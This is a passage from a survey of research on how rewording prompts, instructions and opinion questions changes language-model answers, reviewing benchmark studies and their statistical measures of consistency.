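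Faulty rewordings are easier to rule out as the cause of a score drop when leaked and unleaked questions are reworded in the same way. If a model loses 6 points on questions it saw in training and 5 on comparable questions that were unpublished when it was trained, memorised wording explains at most about 1 point of the drop.

### Reasoning and newer models

Most leading models in late 2026 can reason before they answer, but the evidence that this makes them more consistent is mixed. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's strict accuracy on TruthfulQA from 44.1 to 69.8 percent and reduced the share of questions with a different verdict from 13.7 to 9.5 percent. On SimpleQA, however, that share rose from 15.0 to 20.5 percent. Reasoning may expose a common misconception, but it can't supply an obscure fact that the model never learned. The comparison is rough because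 the number of questions counted also changed, from 388 to 275 on TruthfulQA.

Lunardi and colleagues had models reason through each question five times and chose the answer by vote. Accuracy usually rose by less than 3 percent, while consistency fell by about 7 percent. Many of the models could not follow the procedure reliably, so this result may not apply to newer models trained to reason.

None of these studies tested a leading model from 2026. The closest evidence is Romanou and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Rewording hardly affected Claude's score but lowered GPT-5's by several points. Testing stronger models on the same benchmarks would require better rewordings, since faulty ones would lower even a perfect model's score.

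## Whether models use the meaning of task instructions

When a researcher edits a task instruction, a model can fail by changing its answers even though the meaning is the same, or by keeping its answers even though the meaning has changed. Most of the tests described so far are designed to detect the first failure. Tests for the second resemble CheckList's directional tests, because the researcher makes a change that should alter the answer. One model can fail both ways, for example if it responds more to an instruction's length and punctuation than to its meaning.

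### Misleading instructions that worked

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, looked for the second failure in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds before the tests, so that they could not pick the ones that suited their case.

| Kind | Example |
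|---|---|
| Instructive | [first sentence] Are we justified in saying that "[second sentence]"? |
| Moderately misleading | [first sentence] Can that be paraphrased as: "[second sentence]"? |
| Extremely misleading | [first sentence] Is this a sports news? [second sentence] |
| Irrelevant | [first sentence] If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "[second sentence]"? |
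| Null | [first sentence] [second sentence] |

A person who obeyed a misleading template, such as one asking whether the second sentence paraphrases the first, would do badly at inference. One of the researchers labelled 30 of the training pairs and found that the second sentence followed from the first in 17 but paraphrased it in only one. Webson and Pavlick therefore expected a model that reads instructions as people do to score highest with the instructive templates.

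They tested ALBERT, several sizes of Google's T5, GPT-3, and T0, a version of T5 instruction-tuned on many tasks but not on inference. They further trained most of the models on 4 to 256 labelled pairs, each placed in the template, and plotted accuracy against the number of pairs. For GPT-3, they put the examples in the prompt instead.

The curves for irrelevant and instructive templates were practically the same for every model. Models did much worse with null templates in most cases. T0 learned better from moderately misleading templates than from extremely misleading ones, and ALBERT did the opposite. GPT-3 did about equally well with every kind except null.

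Without examples, only the T0 models scored clearly above chance. The version trained on the most data, T0++, did better on average with instructive templates than with any other kind. But it scored 78 percent when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the instructive templates. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question correctly would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7 percent.

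The answer words mattered more than the template. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed than when "no" meant that. Models also learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a clear instruction answered with "cat" or "dog". They were therefore sensitive to the meaning of some words in the prompt. But they learned more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although the two pairs mean nearly the same thing here.

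### What people do with the same instructions

The training examples may explain much of this. If 32 pairs are all labeled for inference, they are better evidence of the task than an instruction that contradicts them, and a sensible person might also follow the examples. The learning curves therefore can't show that a model failed to understand the odd instruction.

Webson and Pavlick reject the simpler explanation that models ignore the template altogether, because null templates should then have worked as well as the others. But null templates lack punctuation cues as well as an instruction. The irrelevant template in the table still puts the second sentence in quotation marks and ends with a question mark, which hints at a yes-or-no question about that sentence. Webson and Pavlick also found that punctuation had a large effect on irrelevant templates.

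T0++ was given no examples, so examples can't explain its score of 78 percent. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested people in the same situation by having each participant answer one item before seeing any others. For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentence pairs for which the task in the instruction and the task of judging whether the second sentence follows from the first have opposite answers. One item paired the statement that male rabbits are bucks and female rabbits are does with the claim that a female rabbit is a buck. The answer is yes if the instruction asks whether the sentences use similar words, but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

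People still did the inference task when the instruction was irrelevant. When the instruction was a remark about Middle English placed between the sentences, people scored 79 percent and four models scored between 67 and 83 percent. Doing well under an irrelevant instruction is therefore not evidence that a model reads differently from people, and Webson and colleagues withdrew that part of the earlier criticism.

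When given misleading instructions, people usually did the task in the instruction, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, less often, GPT-3.5 did inference instead. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall, but not consistently. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, all of GPT-4's answers fitted the inference task and none of the people's did. The researchers tried each misleading instruction on only five sentence pairs, so results for individual instructions are rough.

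### Swapping one task's instruction for another's

In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (2022), Gu, Zhao and colleagues tested T5 models they had trained to follow paragraph-long task descriptions. For 154 new tasks, they damaged the description, for example by deleting or shuffling words, or replaced it with another task's description. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for four kinds of task, first without examples and then with two worked examples in the prompt.

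| Task | Correct instruction | Words shuffled | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 40.1 / 46.6 | 8.6 / 41.5 | 1.2 / 28.3 |
| Whether a question is answerable | 49.8 / 63.6 | 20.1 / 59.4 | 2.4 / 53.3 |
| Word analogies | 19.7 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 50.5 | 1.8 / 38.2 |
| Purpose of a remark in a dialogue | 43.2 / 57.0 | 7.8 / 49.7 | 2.7 / 33.8 |

Without examples, the instruction mattered a great deal. Guessing between the possible labels would have scored far above 1.2 percent on inference, so the model was probably giving the kind of answer the other task's instruction asked for. Webson and Pavlick could not have seen this effect because they compared only the probabilities of the two answer words, so a model counted as answering "yes" or "no" even if it would have written something else.

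Adding two examples restored much of the lost accuracy, probably in part by showing what an answer looks like. Gu and colleagues write that a random instruction with examples mostly beats the correct instruction alone. It did so on three of the six kinds of task they scored by exact match, but not on inference, where the random instruction with examples scored 28.3 percent and the correct instruction alone scored 40.1 percent. They also found that rewording an instruction had unpredictable effects, and that examples reduced these effects.

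### Instructions seen in training

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested whether models do better with instructions from their training data. The researchers compared those instructions with new ones that 36 graduate students wrote for MMLU and for 14 tasks from a smaller version of BIG-bench.

| Model | Seen in training | New | Difference (points) |
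|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | −2.2 |
| T0++ | 52.6% | 49.8% | −2.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | −5.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | −5.2 |

These differences average 3.8 points, although the paper's text puts the average drop at more than five. The drop varied by task, with Alpaca-7B falling from 32.1 to 16.4 percent on tasks with several categories, while no model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU. The new MMLU instructions were closer to the training instructions in the models' internal representations, and Sun and colleagues suggest this is why MMLU scores fell less. Results also varied more with new instructions, with standard deviations of about 5 points for Flan-T5, compared with about 2 for familiar ones.

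In another test, on seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5-11B did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The model was sensitive to the phrasing but not sensitive enough to the meaning. However, the researchers chose wrong instructions that called for the same form of answer as the right ones. Familiar instructions may have helped by reliably getting the model to answer in that form, while it worked out the task from the question.

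The two sets of instructions also differed in more than familiarity. The training instructions were general, such as an instruction to pick a category for a text, while the students wrote theirs for particular BIG-bench tasks. Some of the drop may come from differences in content or in how clearly the instructions listed the possible answers.

### Rankings under hundreds of instructions

The largest of these studies is by Mizrahi and colleagues, who collected about 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks. For the tasks with machine-written instructions, they had about 200 accepted rewordings each and tried every one on 100 items. They wanted to know whether different instructions rank the models in the same order, and measured this with Kendall's W. If m instructions each rank n models, and R_i is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, then

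$$W = \frac{12}{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}\sum_i \left(R_i-\frac{m(n+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

Here m(n+1)/2 is the average of the models' rank sums. W is 1 if every instruction puts the models in the same order. If two instructions put three models in opposite orders, each model's ranks add up to 4, and W is 0.

On the ten LMENTRY tasks, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so the order depended heavily on the instruction. W was higher on the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks, ranging from 0.63 to 0.87. For those tasks, the researchers added an example of the answer format to every instruction, which may have made the results steadier, and they left out the smallest models. Instructions written by people gave a similarly wide range on 14 other tasks, from 0.32 to 0.91, so machine rewriting was not the only cause.

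Some comparisons between two instructions show larger changes in ranking. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0++ ranked first of 11 models under one instruction and ninth under another. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written instructions, the researchers found at least one pair of instructions under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. But 240 instructions form about 28,700 pairs, and a score of 50 percent on 100 items has a standard error of 5 points, so when models have similar scores, their rankings will differ by chance under some pairs. W is better evidence because it uses all the instructions. It doesn't address Hua and colleagues' objection about rigid scoring, though, since the BIG-bench answers were scored by exact match.

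Which model did best also depended on how the researchers combined scores across instructions. On LMENTRY, models built on LLaMA matched those built on T5 when each used its best instruction, but fell behind on the average over all instructions. The best-instruction score is useful to a developer who can choose a single instruction, while the average matters more to one whose users write their own.

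### The worst wording of a request

Users often mix the instruction and the details of their request in one sentence, so *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested rewordings of whole requests. GPT-4 wrote ten rewordings of each request, and people checked and corrected them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's reply with one it had written itself and estimated the probability that the model's reply was better. Llama-2-70B's average win rate on this measure was 54.9 percent with the best of the eleven wordings of each request, including the original, 9.4 percent with the worst, and 29.2 percent over all wordings. Eleven replies to one unchanged prompt would also vary in quality, so the 45.5-point gap between best and worst overstates the effect of wording.

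Cao and colleagues also used Kendall's W to see whether models agree about which wordings are good. Here each model ranks the wordings of a request. With so few rankings, W can look high by chance, because m unrelated rankings give a W of 1/m on average. The average rank correlation between two models allows for this:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

| Models | W | Expected if unrelated | Average correlation |
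|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |
| Three sizes of Llama-2 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Two sizes of Gemma | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral at 7B | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |

Cao and colleagues treat a W above 0.5 as strong agreement and conclude that models from one family agree more than models in general. But the correlations suggest that two models hardly agree, even within a family. Different wordings may work best for different models, or the rankings may mostly reflect chance differences between replies. Either way, a user can't avoid a bad wording by checking which one failed for another model.

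### Estimating the spread from fewer runs

Testing each of 100 instructions on each of 1,000 items takes 100,000 runs per model. According to Hua and colleagues, PromptEval, a method developed by Polo and colleagues (2024), makes testing more efficient by estimating the distribution of accuracy across prompts.

A simple statistical model shows how a researcher can make such an estimate. Suppose that instruction v has a quality θ_v and item i has a difficulty β_i, and that the chance of a right answer is

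$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_v-\beta_i)}}$$

The researcher tries each instruction on 50 items, for 5,000 runs in all, and finds the qualities and difficulties that best fit the results. The formula then predicts the other 95,000 results. The researcher averages the observed and predicted results for each instruction to get 100 estimated scores, and can then find their median or lowest tenth.

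The statistical model corrects for the chance that some instructions were tested on easier items than others. If one instruction scores 50 percent on items where most instructions score 40, it is probably better than one that scores 70 percent on items where most score 80. But this simple version assumes that a better instruction helps with every item, so it can't show which answers flip when the instruction changes.

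### Templates inside small models

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside models with up to 4 billion parameters. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several tests and examined the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The template usually affected these scores more than the question did. It didn't necessarily affect the answer more, because a template can raise or lower the scores of all four option letters together without changing the model's choice.

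They also compared the model's internal state, a list of numbers h, under two templates with the same meaning. If the states are close, the change in the log-probability of the right answer y is at most about

$$|\Delta \log P(y)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log P(y)\| \times \|\Delta h\|$$

The first factor is how strongly the log-probability responds to a small change in the state, and the second is the distance between the two states. In Llama-3.2-3B, this distance grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, unlike an image classifier, which brings images of the same class closer together.

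The distances for the image classifier and the language model aren't directly comparable. The image classifier's states were all scaled to length 1, so no distance between them could exceed 2. A distance of 70 means that the language model's states weren't scaled this way, and they may simply have become longer in later layers. A large upper limit on the change in the answer also doesn't show that a large change occurs. Better evidence comes from an experiment that forced the two states to be equal at one layer. This made the model less sensitive to the template, although removing a difference partway through would tend to bring the outputs closer whatever had caused the difference.

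### Unusual instructions and newer models

The models that Webson, Sun, Gu, Mizrahi and Cao tested are now mainly of historical interest. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models with instructions that go against what models usually learn in training. The test has 1,012 prompts of eight kinds, half in English and half in Chinese. One prompt asks for ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs, and another asks for three sentences with one, two and three typing errors. Language models judged the replies. Once the researchers had chosen the best judge for each kind of prompt, the judges agreed with human experts 98 percent of the time. The table shows some of the English results, in percent.

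| Model | All eight kinds | Unusual format | Deliberate errors | Code without comments | Question with no right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 73.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 | 83.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 67.2 | 47.5 | 90.3 | 80.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 54.2 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 79.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 30.8 | 82.9 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 40.3 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 85.4 | 34.8 |

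Reasoning models did better overall, and the researchers suggest that reasoning helps a model override its habits. But when a multiple-choice question had no right option, both Qwen3 models they compared pointed this out less often with reasoning than without. These prompts contain no unusual instruction, so they test whether a model notices a faulty question more than whether it follows instructions.

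Some low scores on *Inverse IFEval* may have causes other than habit. One prompt meant to elicit deliberate errors gives the model ten easy questions and tells it that it "can only get 5 of them correct". The researchers wanted exactly five wrong answers, but a reader could take the sentence as a warning that the questions are hard. The model also has to keep count to get exactly five wrong. The best evidence for habit is a comparison with IFEval, an earlier test of ordinary instructions. Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*, so doing well on ordinary instructions did not guarantee doing well on unusual ones.

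Changing the meaning of an instruction is a clearer test if a model that ignores the change would get a predictable score. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave ChatGPT rules that were negated or had "true" and "false" swapped. On one measure, a model that ignored the change would have scored 0 percent, and guessing would have scored 50. ChatGPT scored 70 to 80 percent. On a stricter measure, it mostly scored 10 to 20 percent with the changed rules and more than 20 percent, often more than 30, with the normal ones. ChatGPT evidently used the changed rules, but less reliably than the normal ones.

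Leading models from 2025 could therefore follow many instructions that conflict with their training, whereas T0++ often did inference when the instruction asked for something else. These results come from different tests, so they don't measure how much models have improved. Testing current models on the sentence pairs from Webson and colleagues' 2023 study would allow a direct comparison with both the older models and people.

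## Stated opinions and values under different wordings

A model that says university should be free when asked one way, and says it shouldn't when asked another way, may not have a stable opinion on the subject. The question has no right answer, so neither reply is a factual error. But the inconsistency matters to researchers who use questionnaires to measure a model's political leaning, and to those who want to survey models in place of people.

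### Wording effects in surveys of people

People also change their answers when a question is reworded. In a 1940 American poll, 62 percent of those asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy said no. When a similar group was asked whether the country should forbid such speeches, only 46 percent said yes, although not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and again found that more people would "not allow" the speeches than would "forbid" them.

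A common explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" sounds like approval, so someone without a strong view may say no to both questions. The answers contradict each other as policy, but they express the same lukewarm attitude.

Pollsters put only one wording to each person, so the 16-point gap is a difference between groups and doesn't show how many people would have changed their answers. Researchers can easily find such changes in a model by asking it both wordings in separate conversations, but these are hard to compare with changes in individual people.

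Survey experiments also use changes that do more than reword. The table separates four kinds, with examples from studies of people and models.

| Change | One wording | Another wording | What a changed answer may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewording | What is your opinion on this statement? | What is your view on this statement? | The opinion is unsettled |
| Different connotation | Should the country not allow it? | Should the country forbid it? | The respondent reacts to the tone of a word |
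| Suggestion | Is the country more united or more divided? | Wouldn't you agree that the country is more united? | The respondent goes along with a hint |
| Different question | Should university be free? | Would it be fair to remove the financial burden? | Perhaps nothing, since both answers can be sincere |

Only the first kind tests directly for a stable opinion, because a person with a firm view might still soften an answer to a leading question out of politeness.

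### Whether models share these effects

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses questions from American opinion surveys, changed in five ways that shift people's answers. Two changed the wording, by making the question leading or by using "forbid". The other three reversed the answer options, added "don't know" or removed the middle option. The controls were typing errors and scrambled letters, which don't shift people's answers.

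The researchers collected 50 answers to each question from nine models, seven built on Meta's Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5. To measure the effect of asking about "forbidding" something instead of "allowing" it, they subtracted the number of answers in favour of forbidding from the number against allowing. They then tested whether the average difference across all questions was distinguishable from zero. By this measure, the 1940 poll shows an effect of 16 points.

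No model followed the human pattern for all five changes, and some models' answers shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Every model's answers also shifted under some of the misspellings. The largest Llama 2 model without further training came closest to the human pattern, but misspellings still shifted its answers to three of the five sets of questions.

The chat versions of Llama 2 were further trained on people's ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their answers changed less than those of the versions without this training when a question was leading or used the word "forbid", but more when it contained misspellings. Where misspellings shifted the answers of both versions, the shift was larger for the chat version in 23 of 29 comparisons. Because misspellings change a model's answers without changing the tone of the question,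 it is hard to conclude that the model reacts to the tone of "forbid" as a person would.

People who are confident of an opinion are less affected by such changes in a question. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in nine models by comparing the spread of each model's 50 answers with the size of the shift. The two were unrelated in seven models and weakly related in the other two.

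The result for "forbid" is less certain than the others because it rests on 40 pairs of questions, compared with 271 for the order of options. If the effect varied between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 40 pairs would have a standard error of almost 5 points, and the test would often miss an effect smaller than 10 points. The two versions in the printed example also differ by more than one verb, since one asks whether voting is a privilege that the law can limit and the other asks whether it is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid. People never answered these exact versions, so the models' results are compared with the direction of older results.

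### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, but have no neutral option. The test places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. When the team left out that instruction, four of their ten models never gave a valid answer and a fifth gave only one. Of 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides.

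Researchers tested rewording by writing ten versions of the opening question, for example changing "What is your opinion on the following proposition" to "What is your view". They used the two models that most often gave valid answers, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 0. Every prompt also said that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose. When asked for its "thoughts", GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, but it disagreed when asked for its "view".

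In a second experiment, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-4 classified the replies, and its labels almost always matched those of human annotators.

| Statements out of 62 | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agreed and disagreed across ten wordings, multiple choice | 14 | 23 |
| Both agreed and disagreed across ten prompts, free text | 10 | 13 |
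| Mostly agreed in multiple choice, mostly disagreed in free text | 23 | 19 |
| Mostly disagreed in multiple choice, mostly agreed in free text | 0 | 0 |

Rewording the opening question moved GPT-3.5 from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic scale and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social scale, both of which run from −10 to 10. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. But both models stayed left and libertarian under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado (2024), which found that models' political leanings also kept their direction across questionnaires. The direction of a model's leaning therefore seems steadier than its exact position or its answers to single statements.

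In the last two rows of the table, the format itself probably pushed the models towards agreeing with a listed statement or towards arguing against it in prose, since random wavering would have changed some answers in each direction. In a sample of 200 free-text replies, 158 disagreed with the statement. The models also appeared more right-wing in free text, but a habit of disagreeing would have that effect if most of the economic statements they had accepted before were left-wing.

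Negating a statement helps to separate an opinion from a habit of agreeing. A model with an opinion should reverse its answer and so keep the same political position, whereas a model that agrees with either version should end up on the opposite side. In an earlier study that Röttger and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 stayed left and libertarian when the statements in a political test were negated, but it moved much closer to the centre. Both an opinion and a habit of agreeing may have influenced its answers.

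Röttger and colleagues write that models are far less stable than people. That is plausible when the change is only swapping "opinion" for "view", but they did not test their ten wordings on people, and the "forbid" experiments show that human answers can shift a good deal.

### Moral choices and value questions

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 clear-cut moral choices, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They put each choice in several forms. One offered lettered options, another had the model repeat the action it preferred, and a third asked a yes-or-no question comparing the two actions.

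Most models chose the commonsense action in clear-cut cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in clear-cut cases because their choice depended on the form of the question. Others, mainly commercial models, had clear preferences in ambiguous cases, and these tended to be the same across those models. Tjuatja and colleagues point out that the study was not designed to explain the differences between question forms. Changing the form of a question also changes more than its phrasing.

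Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reported a more favourable result in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They tested models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics, and found the answers fairly consistent across rewordings, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and four languages. The models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving in the United States, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. Consistency varied more from topic to topic in fine-tuned models than in base models, and it was similarly uneven among 165 human participants.

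### How the studies can disagree

Some of the difference between Röttger's results and Moore's comes from the topics. The Political Compass Test consists mostly of statements that people disagree about, while Moore and colleagues also asked about topics that nearly everyone agrees on. Röttger's models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, were also weaker than Moore's GPT-4o.

Forced-choice questions add to the instability because a model that would otherwise present both sides has to choose one, and a small change in wording can decide which. If there were a neutral option, the same model might choose it every time and be scored as perfectly consistent. Neither the varying answers nor the consistent neutral ones would show that the model favours one side.

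The measures also treat near-ties differently. Röttger and colleagues counted a statement as contradictory if even one of ten wordings produced the opposite answer. Moore and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p_j is the distribution of answers under wording j, and H is entropy, the divergence over n wordings is

$$\text{JSD} = H\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} p_j\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} H(p_j)$$

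Suppose a model has a 55 percent chance of agreeing with a statement under one wording and a 45 percent chance under another. At a temperature of 0, it agrees under the first wording and disagrees under the second, which counts as a contradiction. The divergence between the two distributions is only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, so by that measure the model is almost perfectly consistent. Researchers need the temperature-0 comparison to know what the model will reply, but the divergence is more informative about how strongly the model leans.

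### Yes-or-no opinions in newer models

In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and five rewordings of each, and one of the researchers checked them and corrected about 7 percent. The models ran at a temperature of 0 and could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

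The researchers measured consistency as the share of a question's rewordings that received the most common answer. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 90 percent, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored lower.

A score of 90 percent can describe the same behaviour as Röttger's contradictions on 23 and 37 percent of statements, even though it sounds far better. With five rewordings per question, 10 percent of stray answers amounts to one for every two questions. Half the questions would contain a contradiction if no question had more than one stray answer, and a quarter would if the stray answers came in pairs. These figures therefore don't show that the newer models are steadier, though they may well be.

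A high score can also come from a habit of saying yes. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore calculated Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between original and reworded questions, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three steadier models but only 0.31 for the other two. A model that says yes to 90 percent of questions would agree with itself 82 percent of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 87.5 percent would then give a kappa of 0.31. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 also agreed with each other on 92.9 percent of prompts, as one would expect if both nearly always said yes, though the study doesn't report how often they did.

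Claude had the highest kappa but agreed with the other models on only 33 to 48 percent of prompts. Frequent answers of "Neither" could explain this. If so, Claude's consistency came mainly from declining to take sides rather than from holding an opinion on the topic.

The printed rewordings also don't always preserve the original question's meaning. One question asks whether higher education should be free to students. One rewording asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden", which could include rent and food, and another asks whether governments should eliminate tuition fees. A person could think free education is fair and still oppose it as too expensive, so some of the inconsistent answers may be reasonable responses to different questions. Other rewordings ask whether the model supports an idea or whether students have a right to something.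 A model that tends to answer yes would agree with all of these, which would make its views look more consistent than they are.

### Stereotypes and small changes of wording

The BBQ questions fall between factual questions and opinion questions. Each describes a scene with two people from different social groups and asks, for example, which of them did something. Often the scene doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so. If it names one of the two people instead, it may be relying on a stereotype.

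Chataigner and colleagues tested nine open models on BBQ scenes reworded in five ways: changing prepositions, swapping in synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style more formal, and putting the scene into African American English. On average across the five, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.2 percent of its original value. When the rewordings followed no rules, the largest change was 1.8 percent.

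These averages hide differences between kinds of rewording and between groups. Llama-3-8B did 1.9 percent better with formal scenes and 1.6 percent worse with synonyms. When the researchers switched between active and passive voice, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell by 7.3 percent on questions about disability and rose by 3.1 percent on questions about sexual orientation. A developer who checked only the overall score would miss the drop in accuracy on questions about disability.

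The figures for changes between active and passive voice are the least reliable, however. In a check of the researchers' automatic filter, human annotators approved only 43 percent of the voice changes it had accepted. They rejected some because the model had added synonyms or left out relevant content. The drop of 7.3 percent is also one of the most striking results among 45 combinations of rewording and social group for that model, and with so many results, some will look large by chance. The study compares accuracy, so it can't show how many individual answers changed.

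### A check on 2026 models

The most recent evidence comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents ProtectionBench, a set of 285 prompts that ask which of two things to deal with first. Each prompt pairs a person or animal in little danger, such as a dog standing in five centimetres of water, with an object that will soon be damaged, such as an e-book reader in the same water. Four human raters always chose the object, while the nine models tested often chose the person or animal. The researchers don't treat either choice as morally right.

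To check the effect of wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each prompt, telling it to keep every fact and leave both options in their original order. Two other models judged each rewording, and the researchers kept the 262 that both accepted. They read 50 of these and found no change of meaning. Four models then answered each reworded prompt four times. The last column of the table covers all 285 original prompts and shows how often a model picked each option at least once in four runs of the same prompt.

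| Model | Chose the person or animal, original | Reworded | Change in points (95% interval) | Made both choices in four runs of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) | 35% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) | 35% |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) | 10% |

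All four intervals include zero, as do those for a second measure, the share of prompts on which the model chose the person or animal at least once. Li and colleagues report no reliable shift, and add that this doesn't show that arbitrary rewording has no effect. The result for Jev, a system that returns a choice instead of text, is compatible with anything from a drop of 22 points to a rise of almost 10. GLM 5.3 Flash was also one of the two judges of the rewordings, but it judged them without seeing the tested answers.

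The averages don't show whether rewording flipped individual choices. Many would have flipped by chance, since three of the models varied their choice on more than a third of the prompts even when the wording stayed the same. The researchers ran these models at their lowest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, the share of such prompts for Kimi K3 fell from 35 to 15 percent.

A suggestion had a much larger effect. In another experiment, the researchers interrupted a model's reasoning and inserted a sentence saying that protecting a living being should take priority over property. Compared with a neutral sentence, this raised the share of choices for the person or animal by 19 to 38 points in four models. A reminder of the physical facts shifted choices towards the object by 5 points at most. These effects can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the table doesn't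 include these four models and the sentence was added to the reasoning rather than the prompt. But the experiment shows why a study that mixes equivalent rewordings with leading ones can report large effects that come mostly from the suggestions.

### Two readings of the evidence

There are two explanations for why models' stated opinions change with a prompt's wording, and they predict different results. One is that models have no settled opinions. A model has learned from text by people of every political view and can continue a conversation in the manner of any of them, so each prompt leads it to answer as one of many possible speakers. The other is that further training has given models settled positions on some topics but not others.

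| Test | No settled opinions | Settled opinions on certain topics |
|---|---|---|
| Many equivalent rewordings | Flips on most topics | Flips on some topics, few or none on others |
| Multiple choice and free text | The answer follows the format | Settled answers survive the change |
| A negated statement | The model often agrees with both versions | Settled answers reverse |
| A leading question | The model goes along with it | It resists on settled topics |

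The results for rewording favour the second reading. Röttger and colleagues found that the answers that flipped were concentrated in a subset of the statements, and the studies by Scherrer and Moore found that models answer more consistently on questions where people agree. The results for changing the format are harder to reconcile with this reading, because both models reversed their majority answer on about a third of the statements.

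The counts in Röttger's table imply that Mistral 7B gave the same answer under every wording and in both formats on at least 15 and at most 39 of the 62 statements. For GPT-3.5, the range is 7 to 39, leaving aside replies that took neither side. These consistent answers may not all reflect opinions, since a model that tended to disagree with statements regardless of their content would also answer consistently.

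Röttger and colleagues describe the models they tested much as the second reading does. The models gave the same opinion on some statements however the prompt was phrased, but their opinions on others varied. The researchers recommend limiting claims about a model's values to the setting tested, and suggest that more thorough training could make future models more consistent. Consistent answers alone would not settle the matter, because training can also make a model habitually agree or decline to answer. Researchers could check for habitual agreement by negating the statements, and for declining to answer by counting neutral responses.

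## Which tasks and which rewordings change answers most

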